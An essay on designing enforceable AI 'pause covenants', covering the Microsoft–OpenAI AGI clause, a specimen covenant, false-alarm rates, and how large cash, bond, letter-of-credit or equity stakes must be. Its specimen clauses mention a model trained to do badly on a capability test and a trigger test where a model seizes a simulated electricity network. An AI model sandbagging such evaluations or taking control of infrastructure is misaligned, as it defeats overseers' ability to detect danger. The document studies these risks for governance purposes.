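The best-known trigger in an AI contract depended on a capability that the parties could not agree on, although it did not require a pause. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 in return for access to the company's technology, excluding AGI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item on the exhibits in Musk v. Altman, quotes the contract's definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, according to a description of OpenAI's structure that Fortune (2024) quoted. OpenAI therefore had the power to make a declaration that it would gain from.

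Reuters asks how anyone could measure the performance this definition requires without deploying the system, and how to put an economic value on many jobs. In 2023 the companies agreed on a test that looked more measurable. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* described this as passing a $100 billion profit mark. But on the reported wording the systems needed only the ability to earn that much, so someone would still have had to forecast their profits. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, since a product might qualify just by being popular.

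By 2025 OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*. Microsoft wanted the clause removed. The two companies compromised in October 2025:

- An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
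- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period.

OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, so a lot of money depended on the panel. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* raised the question of who would choose the experts. The companies' announcement specified neither who would choose them nor what definition they would apply. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Microsoft in February that the definition and the process were unchanged.

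Two months later they were apparently gone. Under an amendment announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement never mentions AGI, but Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the clause no longer applies. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel, or any duty on OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI. The immediate cause was OpenAI's wish to sell through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break their contract.

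The panel was an improvement because it took the decision away from a party with billions at stake. But experts who disagree about what AGI means will not agree on whether it has arrived, so a pause covenant needs a defined test as well as an independent tester. Microsoft and OpenAI could replace the uncertain event with dates, but this would not work for a pause covenant because a fixed date would have no connection with danger. As the only parties, the two companies could also drop the clause without asking anyone else, and the same could happen to a pause covenant.

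### Length, breach and time to cure

A six-month pause is easy to apply because its end date is known. But it may be too short to build the missing safeguards, and it is much too long if the test that triggered it was wrong. A pause that lasts until an evaluator approves the safeguards fits the purpose better, but it could stop a company for years, and courts are less willing to enforce an indefinite restraint. A sensible compromise is a fixed period that ends early if a second test clears the model.

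Once one model has a dangerous capability, its successors will probably have it too, and each could trigger another six-month pause. After the first pause, a new report should therefore trigger another only if the agreed safeguards are missing.

The contract should define a breach as an act that leaves a record, such as using compute on a forbidden run after the deadline. If the developer promises only "reasonable efforts" to pause, the parties will argue about whether its efforts were reasonable. The definition should also cover acts by subsidiaries and contractors.

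To cure a breach, the developer should have to stop training within a day or two and lock away whatever it trained, and it should get this chance only once. Commercial contracts often allow 30 days after notice, which would be a serious mistake here because a developer could train for the whole 30 days and then stop without losing anything. The developer should have to lock away what it trained because the improved model still exists after training stops.

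### Who decides

A court can hear every question and order a company to stop, but it is slow and mostly public. An arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties appoint, can keep trade secrets confidential and may know the industry. In an expert determination, a specialist answers only one defined question, such as whether a run exceeded the limit, and the parties agree in advance to accept the answer unless there was fraud or an obvious mistake. Parties sometimes also use experts to calculate damages.

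Expert determination suits the technical questions in a pause covenant, and a court or arbitrator can decide the rest. The pause must continue during any dispute, because otherwise a developer could avoid a six-month pause by disputing it for six months.

### A specimen covenant

Developer A is worth $1 trillion. B enforces the covenant, which lasts five years. E is a named evaluator, and F is a second evaluator independent of E.

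1. A covered run is any training that brings the total computing used to make a model above 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of training data, by A or by its affiliates and contractors. The limit halves each year. Safety training that E approves in advance is exempt.
2. A gives E full access to every new model before release, and to every model in a covered run at least once every three months. If A withholds access for seven days, E may issue a trigger report without a test. If E can no longer act, F replaces it and B appoints a new F.
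3. A trigger report is E's written statement that one of A's models, without human help, took control of E's simulated electricity network in at least 50 of 100 attempts.
4. Within 48 hours of a trigger report, A stops all covered runs, and it starts none for six months. The pause continues during any dispute.
5. Within 14 days of a report based on a test, A may ask F to repeat the test on a different, unpublished network. F reports within a further 30 days. If the model succeeds in fewer than 50 of 100 attempts, the pause ends.
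6. After one full pause, a report based on a test starts another only if E also finds that the safeguards listed in the schedule are missing.
7. A breaches the covenant if it continues or starts a covered run during a pause, after the first 48 hours, or if it trains a model to do badly on the test. A may cure a forbidden run once, by stopping it within 48 hours of discovery or notice and locking away the resulting model until the pause ends.
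8. The evaluators' reports are final except for fraud or obvious error. A named expert decides within 14 days whether a run is covered. A court decides everything else.
9. If A does not cure a breach, it forfeits the stake.

### False alarms and loopholes

The number of attempts in clause 3 affects how often the test gives the wrong result. Suppose a model's true success rate at taking over the network is 30 percent. If E made ten attempts and required five successes, the model would meet that requirement by luck about 15 percent of the time. If A produced five such models in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 56 percent. With 100 attempts and 50 successes required, the chance for each model is far below 0.1 percent. More attempts also make the test less likely to miss a dangerous model. If a model's true success rate were 60 percent, the ten-attempt test would miss it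 about 17 percent of the time, and the 100-attempt test less than 2 percent of the time.

Test results can also be wrong for reasons other than luck. The model may have memorised a solution, which is why F uses an unpublished network. Both networks may also be easier than a real one with alert defenders, and a retest would not reveal that. A false alarm that F corrects delays A by about six weeks at most. But A will naturally ask for a retest every time, and this lets some dangerous models through. If each test independently catches 90 percent of them, the two together catch only 81 percent.

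E should also test A's best existing model before anyone signs. If that model already passes, the first trigger report could arrive within days, so the parties need to decide whether they want an immediate pause or a harder test.

The specimen deals with some attempts at evasion better than others:

| What A might do | Result |
|---|---|
| Split a large run into smaller ones for the same model | Breach, because the computing adds up |
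| Move the run to a subsidiary | Breach |
| Keep E away from a new model | E can start the pause |
| Finish a run between two quarterly tests | Allowed, but E tests the model before release |
| Train a model to fail the test | Breach, if B can prove it |
| Run many small experiments | Allowed |
| Release a model that passed the test | Allowed |
| Use existing models to automate research | Allowed |

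The last two are serious gaps. A could sell access to the model that caused the pause, or use it for six months to prepare a better training run. The parties could easily add a ban on releasing that model. A ban on using it for research would be harder to draft, but they could avoid having to define research by forbidding all internal use of the model except for safety tests that E approves.

A needs the exemption for safety training to correct a dangerous flaw in a large model during the pause, because even a little fine-tuning would otherwise count as a covered run. The exemption is also a risk, because A will be tempted to describe ordinary improvements as safety work, and E will have to judge each request. E can halt the main work of a $1 trillion company with a letter and then decide which parts may continue, so A will want a say in choosing E, and B will want to make sure that E does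 not depend on A for other business.

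## Calculating how large the stake must be

Under Clause 9 of the specimen covenant, Developer A forfeits its stake if it breaks the pause, but the clause leaves the amount blank. If the amount is too low, A will break the covenant and lose the stake. If it is too high, A may be unable to post it, and a court is more likely to refuse to enforce the forfeiture.

### The basic condition

Let G be what A gains by breaking the pause, before any penalty, and let S be the stake. A loses the stake only if someone detects the breach, B proves it and B actually gets the money. The chance that all of this happens is the chance of collection, p. A breach then costs A an average of p × S, so A does better by keeping its promise only if

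p × S > G, which is the same as S > G / p.

If a developer is certain to gain $100 billion by breaking the pause, and there is a 50 percent chance that its stake will be collected, the stake must be more than $200 billion to deter it. At exactly $200 billion, the developer's expected loss would be $100 billion, the same as its gain, so on average it would break even.

Collecting the stake requires detection, proof and payment to all succeed. If each independently has an 80 percent chance, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time, so assuming a 50 percent chance of collection is not especially pessimistic.

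| Gain from breach | Stake needed if p is 25% | If p is 50% | If p is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | $11 billion |
| $100 billion | $400 billion | $200 billion | $111 billion |
| $1 trillion | $4 trillion | $2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

A is worth $1 trillion, so it could not post any of the stakes in the last row. Better monitoring lowers the required stake, but even if collection were certain, the stake would have to exceed the gain.

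The stake must be larger if A would forfeit it some time after the breach. If the delay is three years and A discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the required stake rises from $200 billion to $266 billion. The parties can avoid this increase by holding the stake in an account whose earnings A also forfeits.

A larger stake can also reduce the chance of collecting it, because A will fight harder to keep it and a judge will be more sceptical of it. If doubling the stake to $400 billion cut the chance of collection from 50 to 20 percent, the average cost of a breach would fall from $100 billion to $80 billion.

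### What a breach is worth

The gain from breach is how much more A would be worth if it broke the pause than if it kept it, given what its rivals do. This is much smaller than the full value of leading, because A might lead even if it pauses and might still lose if it cheats. Suppose the leading developer will end up worth $1 trillion more than the runner-up, and A has a 40 percent chance of leading if it pauses and a 50 percent chance if it carries on. Breaking the pause then gains A 10 percent of $1 trillion, or $100 billion.

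*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses the same measure for agreements between two states. In its simple model, the most stable agreement gives the first state to defect the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. An agreement is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, since the defector would suffer from a catastrophe too. The same is true of a company, but its owners will count only the harm they would suffer themselves.

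Nobody can measure the gain precisely, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that lost sales would be a fairly small part of it. The company's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At that rate, a six-month pause that stopped every sale would cost it about $34 billion in revenue, but the specimen covenant stops training without stopping sales. A gain of $100 billion would therefore have to come mostly from A's position against its rivals.

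The stock market shows how uncertain the value of that position is. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading in November 2026 (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at $97.17, which valued the company at $1.8 trillion including shares it may have to issue later (Business Standard, *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*). The fall was worth roughly $265 billion. First-day trading is unusually erratic, but with swings that large, the parties cannot use the share price to tell whether a six-month pause is worth $50 billion or $300 billion. They should choose a figure towards the top of the plausible range, because a stake that is even slightly too small does not deter.

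The contract can also reduce the gain by requiring A to permanently give up the model it trained in breach whenever B collects the stake. A then keeps its gain only if B fails to collect, and the condition becomes S > G × (1 − p) / p. With a gain of $100 billion, the required stake falls from $200 billion to $100 billion if the chance of collection is 50 percent, and from $125 billion to $25 billion if it is 80 percent. The actual reduction would be smaller, because A's engineers would remember what they learned and might already have used the model in their research.

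### Fines, efficient breach and limited assets

The economist Gary Becker gave the classic account of this kind of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by breaking it than by obeying it, given the chance and severity of punishment. Catching offenders is expensive, while a fine costs society little to impose, so a government can save money by catching fewer people and fining them more. By the same reasoning, B could demand an enormous stake instead of paying for evaluators.

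Becker also pointed out that people who dislike risk respond more to a larger fine, while people who are drawn to risk respond more to a higher chance of being caught. A developer that is losing the race and has little left to protect may well behave like someone drawn to risk.

A fine can be based on either the harm from an offence or the offender's gain. Becker favoured basing it on harm. If an offence does $10 billion of damage and offenders are made to pay half the time, a $20 billion fine makes them pay for the damage on average, and they will still go ahead when they gain more than $10 billion. Economists who defend efficient breach reason the same way about contracts. They see no reason to prevent a breach if the party that breaks the contract can fully compensate the other side and still be better off.

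That argument requires the payment to cover everyone's loss, and no payment to B would compensate the public for a catastrophe. The stake should therefore exceed A's gain, even if B itself loses nothing. But such a stake also deters harmless breaches, including those that follow a false alarm, which makes the retest in clause 5 more important.

Becker's idea of substituting large fines for detection fails when the offender cannot pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $1 million who might cause $10 million of damage will behave as though the damage were at most $1 million, since nobody can collect more from them. Such people may take too little care, engage in risky activities too often and buy too little insurance.

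Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and argues that no AI company could pay for a comparable disaster. A pause covenant has an advantage over ordinary liability because it penalises the breach whether or not a disaster follows. The stake therefore has to match A's gain, not the possible harm, which in the specimen case means $200 billion instead of $16 trillion. But a developer worth $1 trillion would still be judgment-proof if the required stake were $2 trillion.

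Friedman proposes that the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot, each in proportion to the risk it creates. This would do little directly to deter A from breaching a pause covenant, because A loses no more when its rivals pay. But it would give the rivals a strong reason to watch A, and a higher chance of detection would reduce the stake A has to post.

### Evidence from models of a race

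*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing to complete a fixed number of steps. In each round a developer can work safely, which costs more, or unsafely, which is faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they share it if they finish together. A developer that works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. The two developers are drawn from a population of 100 players who tend to copy strategies that have done well.

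In the main calculations, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. The results fall into three ranges, depending on the risk of disaster:

- Below about 33 percent, the two developers do better if both are unsafe, because the extra speed outweighs the risk.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, both would do better if both were safe, but copying successful players leads them towards unsafe work.
- Above 78 percent, they learn to work safely without any intervention.

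Han and colleagues then let the developers agree in advance to be safe. The agreement took effect only if both accepted it, and either the other developer or an outside institution could punish one that cheated. In the middle range, these agreements often made unsafe work much rarer. In the low range, developers that wanted to take risks declined to commit and went unpunished. Punishing every unsafe developer, committed or not, held them back even though the developers would have gained from the risk. Some cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

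This is encouraging for voluntary covenants but weak evidence for cash stakes, because the punishment in the model is a loss of speed. In the stronger version, a cheat that had been working at 1.5 times the safe speed drops to half the safe speed. This removes the gain from cheating and can be imposed on a developer however little money it has. The nearest equivalents in a contract are a court order to stop and the loss of the forbidden model. The model also includes only losses to the developer that caused the disaster. If it included harm to the public, the range in which unsafe work is best for everyone would shrink, and a developer that declined to commit would look much more worrying.

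A laboratory version of the race raises a different doubt about the formula. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after every further round. Unsafe moves also brought a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the chance that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

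Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe moves. The opponent's last move was a better predictor, since participants were substantially more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had chosen one. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, though the evidence for this is less consistent. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their registered predictions had failed, so other researchers need to confirm them.

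A board with lawyers and a $200 billion deposit at risk will probably calculate more carefully than a participant in a short game. Still, the experiment suggests that reassuring a developer about its rivals could do more to make it keep its promise than moderately increasing the stake.

### Deposits in public-good games

Economists have studied refundable deposits as a way to enforce international agreements, particularly on climate change, where no government has authority over the parties. They usually model the problem as a public-good game. Suppose five players each have $20 and can put $10 into a common project. Every dollar in the project pays 40 cents to each of the five. If all five contribute, each puts in $10 and gets back $20. But a player who holds back saves $10 and loses only $4 of the return, so everyone is tempted to hold back and the project gets nothing.

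*Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes that each player first pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If everyone pays, those who then contribute get their deposits back and the others forfeit them. If anyone refuses to pay, the institution returns all the deposits and the ordinary game goes ahead. An earlier version, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007), proves that once everyone has paid a deposit larger than the net gain from not contributing, contributing is each player's best choice. In the example that gain is $6, so a deposit of $7 is enough. This is the condition S > G / p when collection is certain, and the deposit is again much smaller than the $20 that each player receives from the project.

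The institution never has to pursue anyone for payment, and the 2007 paper suggests requiring players to prove that they contributed. A pause covenant could likewise require A to prove from its computing records that it had stopped, which would raise the chance of collecting the stake.

Gerber and Wichardt also show that the players must be able to afford both the deposit and the contribution. If the goal is too ambitious for the players' budgets, Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing it into stages and reusing the same deposits. A pause is harder to divide, because if A had posted only enough to deter one month of forbidden training, it could forfeit that deposit, refuse to post any more and train for the other five months.

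In a laboratory experiment, Cherry and McEvoy (2013), *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, found that deposits achieved nearly all of the possible benefit if an agreement required full participation. Deposits were far less effective, and sometimes disruptive, if it required only some of the players to join. Another experiment, *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, found that punishing people who broke an agreement improved compliance only if there was also a way to enforce participation. These results raise a serious concern about a covenant that only two or three of the frontier developers sign.

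A later experiment suggests that deposits smaller than the formula requires may still help. In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (2017), Cherry and McEvoy report that deposits too small to deter cheating still increased contributions, apparently because paying one helped the players coordinate. An affordable stake might similarly reassure a developer's rivals. But the players played for small sums, so it would be rash to rely on this effect against a temptation of $100 billion.

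Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, study players who meet repeatedly and can build up the stake in instalments. Cooperation normally collapses when everyone knows which round is last, because nobody can punish cheating afterwards. A refundable stake solves this, but it must be at least as large as the extra payoff from cheating in the final round. If a player gets 0.6 from cooperating in that round and 1 from cheating, the minimum stake is 0.4, however long the players have cooperated. Late instalments cost the least because the money is tied up for less time.

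This is of limited use to A, because a trigger report could arrive in the first month, before A had paid in enough to make a breach unprofitable. Most of the stake therefore has to be in place from the start. Salizzoni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agreements that parties might leave early, but they assume that each party can see what the others do, which is not true of training runs.

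### How reciprocal stakes reduce the gain

If only developer A is bound, keeping a six-month pause sets it back six months against every rival, and a breach avoids that whole delay. If A and its main rival have both posted stakes and must both pause, and either may resume as soon as it catches the other in breach, then a breach gains A time on that rival only until the rival finds out.

Assume that six months of lead is worth $100 billion to A, or about $17 billion a month. Assume also that the rival either discovers a breach after one month or never does, and that discovery always leads to forfeiture. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, a breach gains A an average of three and a half months, worth about $58.3 billion. The required stake is then $58.3 billion divided by 50 percent, or about $117 billion.

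| Chance of discovery | Stake if A alone must pause | Stake if both must pause and the rival resumes after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 billion | $117 billion |
| 80% | $125 billion | $42 billion |
| 90% | $111 billion | $28 billion |

Reciprocity therefore helps most when monitoring is good, and it does very little about a breach that nobody notices. It may also work better than the table indicates if developers fear falling behind more than they want to pull ahead, as the race experiment weakly suggests. A developer that keeps a reciprocal pause does not fall behind the others that keep it.

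The disadvantage is that one breach ends the pause for everyone, so the public loses protection just when a developer is known to be cheating. The parties could keep the rival paused and pay it A's forfeited stake as compensation, but A would then keep its lead for longer, so the stake would have to be larger. Salizzoni and colleagues find the same trade-off in a public-good game with eight players. If some players keep cooperating after one has cheated, the group loses less, but the cheat still benefits from their efforts, so a larger deposit is needed to deter cheating. Reciprocal stakes among American competitors must also comply with antitrust law, and they do not bind any developer that refuses to sign.

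### Comparison with statutory fines and company finances

Existing AI laws impose much smaller penalties. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

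Only the European fine grows with the company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the 2026 total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine on that revenue about $1.5 billion.

| Penalty | Maximum | Largest gain it would deter at a 50% chance of collection |
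|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $500,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act, on estimated 2026 revenue | About $1.5 billion | About $750 million |
| Stake in the specimen case | $200 billion | $100 billion |

The American fines could add up over multiple violations, but it would take 200,000 violations of SB 53 to reach $200 billion. Legislators wrote these penalties mainly to enforce transparency and safety procedures. The penalties may be adequate for that, but they are far too small to stop a frontier developer that wants to continue training.

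The size of the stake is also a problem for the developer. Anthropic is the only frontier developer that has listed its shares as a company devoted to AI, so its finances are the best public guide to what one could post:

| Anthropic | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual figure, which US listing rules require an auditor to check |
| Revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $33.24 billion | Interim figure, unaudited |
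| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | Interim figure, unaudited |
| Cash and short-term investments after the listing | $232.4 billion | Company estimate, unaudited |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $895.4 billion | Disclosed in the updated filing; treat as unaudited |
| Market value at first close | $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion with shares it may have to issue | Market price, not an accounting figure |

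The cash figure comes from the news aggregator HeadTopics, in *Anthropic Closes First Trading Day at $97.17, 17% Above IPO Price*, so it needs checking against the prospectus. If it is right, a $200 billion cash stake would tie up 86 percent of the company's cash, which it needs for computing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also returned to an operating loss by that quarter. It therefore could not rebuild the fund from profits. Its much larger net loss of $104 billion over nine months is a poor measure of its ability to pay, because most of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar items.

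Shares are the obvious alternative to cash, but even all of the co-founders' shares would be worth less than the specimen stake. The Korea Times reported that the seven co-founders together owned about 10 percent of Anthropic, a holding worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. A covenant that relies on cash is therefore affordable only if the gain from breach is well below $100 billion or the chance of collection is well above 50 percent. For example, with a gain of $20 billion and a 90 percent chance of collection, the stake would be about $22 billion, which Anthropic could plausibly post.

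### If the winner could ignore the loss

Some people believe that the first developer to build a sufficiently capable system could gain decisive power over its competitors and perhaps over governments. Friedman includes dominant geopolitical leverage among the possible rewards of moving first. A company in that position would find $200 billion trivial, and might be able to defy the court that ordered it to pay. Putting the money in escrow beforehand would secure the payment, but the loss would still be trivial to the company.

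Even a small increase in the chance of gaining decisive power can outweigh a cash stake. If A's leaders value that power at $100 trillion, and a breach raises their chance of getting it by one percentage point, the gain from breach grows by $1 trillion. If there is a 50 percent chance that the stake would be collected, it would have to be $2 trillion larger to offset that gain.

The best reply is that most breaches would give a developer only a few months' lead. Frontier developers have often caught up with one another in about that time, and a lead that short usually brings extra customers and investment, not control of the world. On this view, whether to breach is a large but ordinary commercial decision, and a large stake can change it.

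The reply is fairly convincing for a short pause today, but it weakens as AI takes over more of the work of AI research. A developer whose models greatly speed up its own progress could turn a three-month lead into a year's lead, rather than lose it as rivals catch up. A's leaders decide whether to break the covenant, so what they believe about this matters more than whether they are right. If they think the next training run could settle the race, B should not rely on a cash stake and needs a physical or legal means of stopping the run.

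## Choosing what is posted: cash, surety bonds, letters of credit or equity

A stake of about $22 billion would deter Developer A from a breach worth $20 billion if B had a 90 percent chance of collecting it. Developer A could post the stake in several forms, which differ in how much money they tie up and in what B must show to get paid.

| Stake | Who pays B | Who bears the loss in the end | Main cost to A | Typical failure |
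|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | Escrow agent | A | Lost use of the money | Bankruptcy or a fight over the release |
| Surety bond | Surety | A, or the surety if A is insolvent | Premium, probably collateral | The surety contests the claim |
| Letter of credit | Bank | A, or the bank if A is insolvent | Fee and reduced borrowing | Expiry without a replacement |
| Equity | Owners, in shares | The owners who forfeit or are diluted | Very little before a breach | The gain outgrows the shares |

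Some regulators also accept self-bonding, a company's own promise to pay, but A's signature on the covenant already gives B that.

### Cash in escrow

A transfers the money to an escrow agent, usually a bank or trust company, with written instructions. The agent might pay out if it receives both the named expert's decision that A carried out a covered run during a pause and B's statement that A did not cure the breach. Otherwise, it returns the money after five years.

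The main cost of escrow to A is the return it could have earned elsewhere. If the money earns 4 percent in government securities and A expects 10 percent from its own business, keeping $22 billion in escrow costs A about $1.3 billion a year. If A goes bankrupt, its other creditors may argue that the money still belongs to A, so B should take a security interest, a legal claim that ranks ahead of theirs. If A and B give the escrow agent contradictory instructions, the agent will usually hold the money until a court rules.

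A fixed sum can also become too small. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure foreign governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they class escrow among the more speculative options. They note that if AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that look very large today may later seem trivial. Intentions can also change as new people take charge or as great power comes within reach. A five-year stake therefore has to deter both the board that signs and the least cautious board that A might plausibly have in the fifth year.

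### Surety bonds

A surety bond involves three parties and works as follows:

1. A applies to a surety, which examines its finances and its record of keeping contracts.
2. A signs an indemnity agreement, a promise to repay whatever the surety pays out, and may have to hand over collateral.
3. The surety issues a bond to B for a fixed maximum, and A pays a yearly premium.
4. If A breaches the covenant, B claims on the bond. The surety investigates and pays if the claim is valid.
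5. The surety recovers the money from A.

Because of the last step, a bond guarantees payment to B but does not insure A against its own breach. A developer that could pass the cost of a breach to an insurer would have little reason to stop. A solvent developer loses as much under a bond as under a plain promise to pay, so the bond adds deterrence only by making collection more likely.

At an assumed premium of 1 percent, a $22 billion bond would cost A $220 million a year, much less than escrow. But B would find it harder to collect, because a surety can generally raise the same defences as A, including the penalty rule, and may escape liability if A and B materially change the covenant without the surety's consent.

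Sureties are also unlikely to write such a bond. The members of ICISA, an international association of credit insurers and sureties, guaranteed obligations of €1.6 trillion in 2025, collected €7.6 billion in premiums and paid €1.9 billion in claims. The bond would add only about 1 percent to what they guarantee, but a claim on it would be roughly ten times what they paid out that year. American sureties made an underwriting profit of about $2.35 billion in 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End* (2026). One such loss would equal about nine years of profit at that rate.

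Federal rules also normally bar a surety certified by the US Treasury from carrying more than 10 percent of its capital and surplus on one risk, according to FindLaw's *Limitation of risk* (2025). Liberty Mutual, which calls itself the largest American surety, gives its limit as $2.6 billion, and Chubb's *Surety Bonds* gives a combined limit of $2.118 billion for its companies. It would take nine sureties with Liberty Mutual's limit to write the $22 billion bond. The whole American property and casualty industry had a surplus of about $1.2 trillion at the end of 2025, according to Verisk's *Limited catastrophe impacts supported P&C underwriting profitability*. If every insurer carried 10 percent of its surplus, together they could cover about $120 billion. That would be enough for the $22 billion bond, but not for the $200 billion stake that A would need if a breach were worth $100 billion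 and the chance of collection were 50 percent.

A surety may write a larger bond if it protects the excess through co-insurance, reinsurance or other methods, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026). One of those methods, according to FindLaw, is to hold pledged assets worth at least as much as the excess. But if A has to pledge nearly $20 billion to get a $22 billion bond, it might as well use escrow and save the premium.

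Splitting the bond into smaller ones does not help much either. The National Academies note that surety capacity has influenced how certain very large construction projects are packaged into contracts. A bridge and its approach roads can be covered by separate contracts, and one can fail without the other, but a pause is a single promise, so if A broke it, B would claim on every bond at once. Sureties could plausibly cover a few billion dollars, but probably not $22 billion without collateral.

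### Letters of credit

With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay B when B presents certain documents, and A must reimburse the bank. The bank checks only that the documents match the letter, whereas a surety investigates the breach. The bank normally pays within days. If the claim was wrong, A has to sue to get the money back. Courts rarely block payment except for fraud.

If the only document B must present is its own statement that A broke the covenant, B can take $22 billion without proving the breach. A should insist that B also be required to present the expert's written decision.

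The bank charges a fee and counts the letter towards what it is willing to lend A. US law generally stops a national bank from lending one borrower more than 15 percent of the bank's capital, with some extra room for well-secured loans. This type of letter counts as a loan, so A would probably need letters from several banks, which would want collateral for the same reasons a surety would.

Many letters of credit run for only a year, and a bank may refuse to renew when A's finances weaken, which is when B most needs the protection. The covenant should let B draw the full amount if A has not supplied a replacement 60 days before expiry. That money should go into escrow, since A has not yet broken the pause.

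### Catastrophe bonds pay on harm

Insurance has a place in AI safety, but for covering damage from disasters rather than binding a developer to pause. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for frontier developers. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it as collateral, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurs, the collateral pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back.

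The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would demand another four to six times that for taking the risk. A developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year. If five developers each paid $10 million, this would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which the proposal suggests could later grow to $3 billion to $5 billion. Developers with worse safety practices would pay more.

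Such a bond could help victims, which a pause stake might not do. But it would be a very weak way to enforce a pause. A developer that ignored its trigger and had no accident would keep its gain, and if there were a disaster, investors would bear the insured loss. If the developer's $10 million annual payment rose tenfold, it would pay only $90 million more a year, against a gain of $20 billion.

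Any instrument that pays out only after harm occurs pays too late to prevent that harm. In *Foom Liability*, an online discussion of AI disasters, one commenter objects that nobody could bring a claim after human extinction. Another replies with the economist Robin Hanson's argument that each such disaster would probably have many near misses for which someone could sue. This is a reasonable defence of liability in general, but a developer would forfeit a pause stake for failing to pause, even if no disaster or near miss had occurred.

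### Escrowed and newly issued shares

Equity requires no cash in advance, and its value rises with the company's. Let V be A's value if it complies and W its value after a breach, before any forfeiture. Suppose the owners forfeit a fraction f of their shares if B succeeds in collecting, and the chance of collection is p. After a breach, they keep shares worth (1 − p × f) × W on average. They do better by complying only if V is larger than that, which means

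f > (1 − V/W) / p.

If V is $1 trillion, W is $1.1 trillion and the chance of collection is 50 percent, the fraction of shares staked must exceed about 18 percent. Those shares would be worth $200 billion after the breach, the same as the cash stake needed to offset a $100 billion gain. If W is $2 trillion, the required fraction reaches 100 percent. No equity stake is then enough, because owners who staked every share would still break even on average by breaching.

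| Value after breach | Fraction needed if p is 50% | If p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 trillion | 18% | 10% |
| $1.5 trillion | 67% | 37% |
| $2 trillion | 100% | 56% |

Equity therefore solves only part of the problem that Patell and Guest raise. An 18 percent forfeiture never becomes trivial, because it grows with whatever A wins. But if the chance of collecting it is only 50 percent, it doesn't deter a breach that adds more than 10 percent to A's value.

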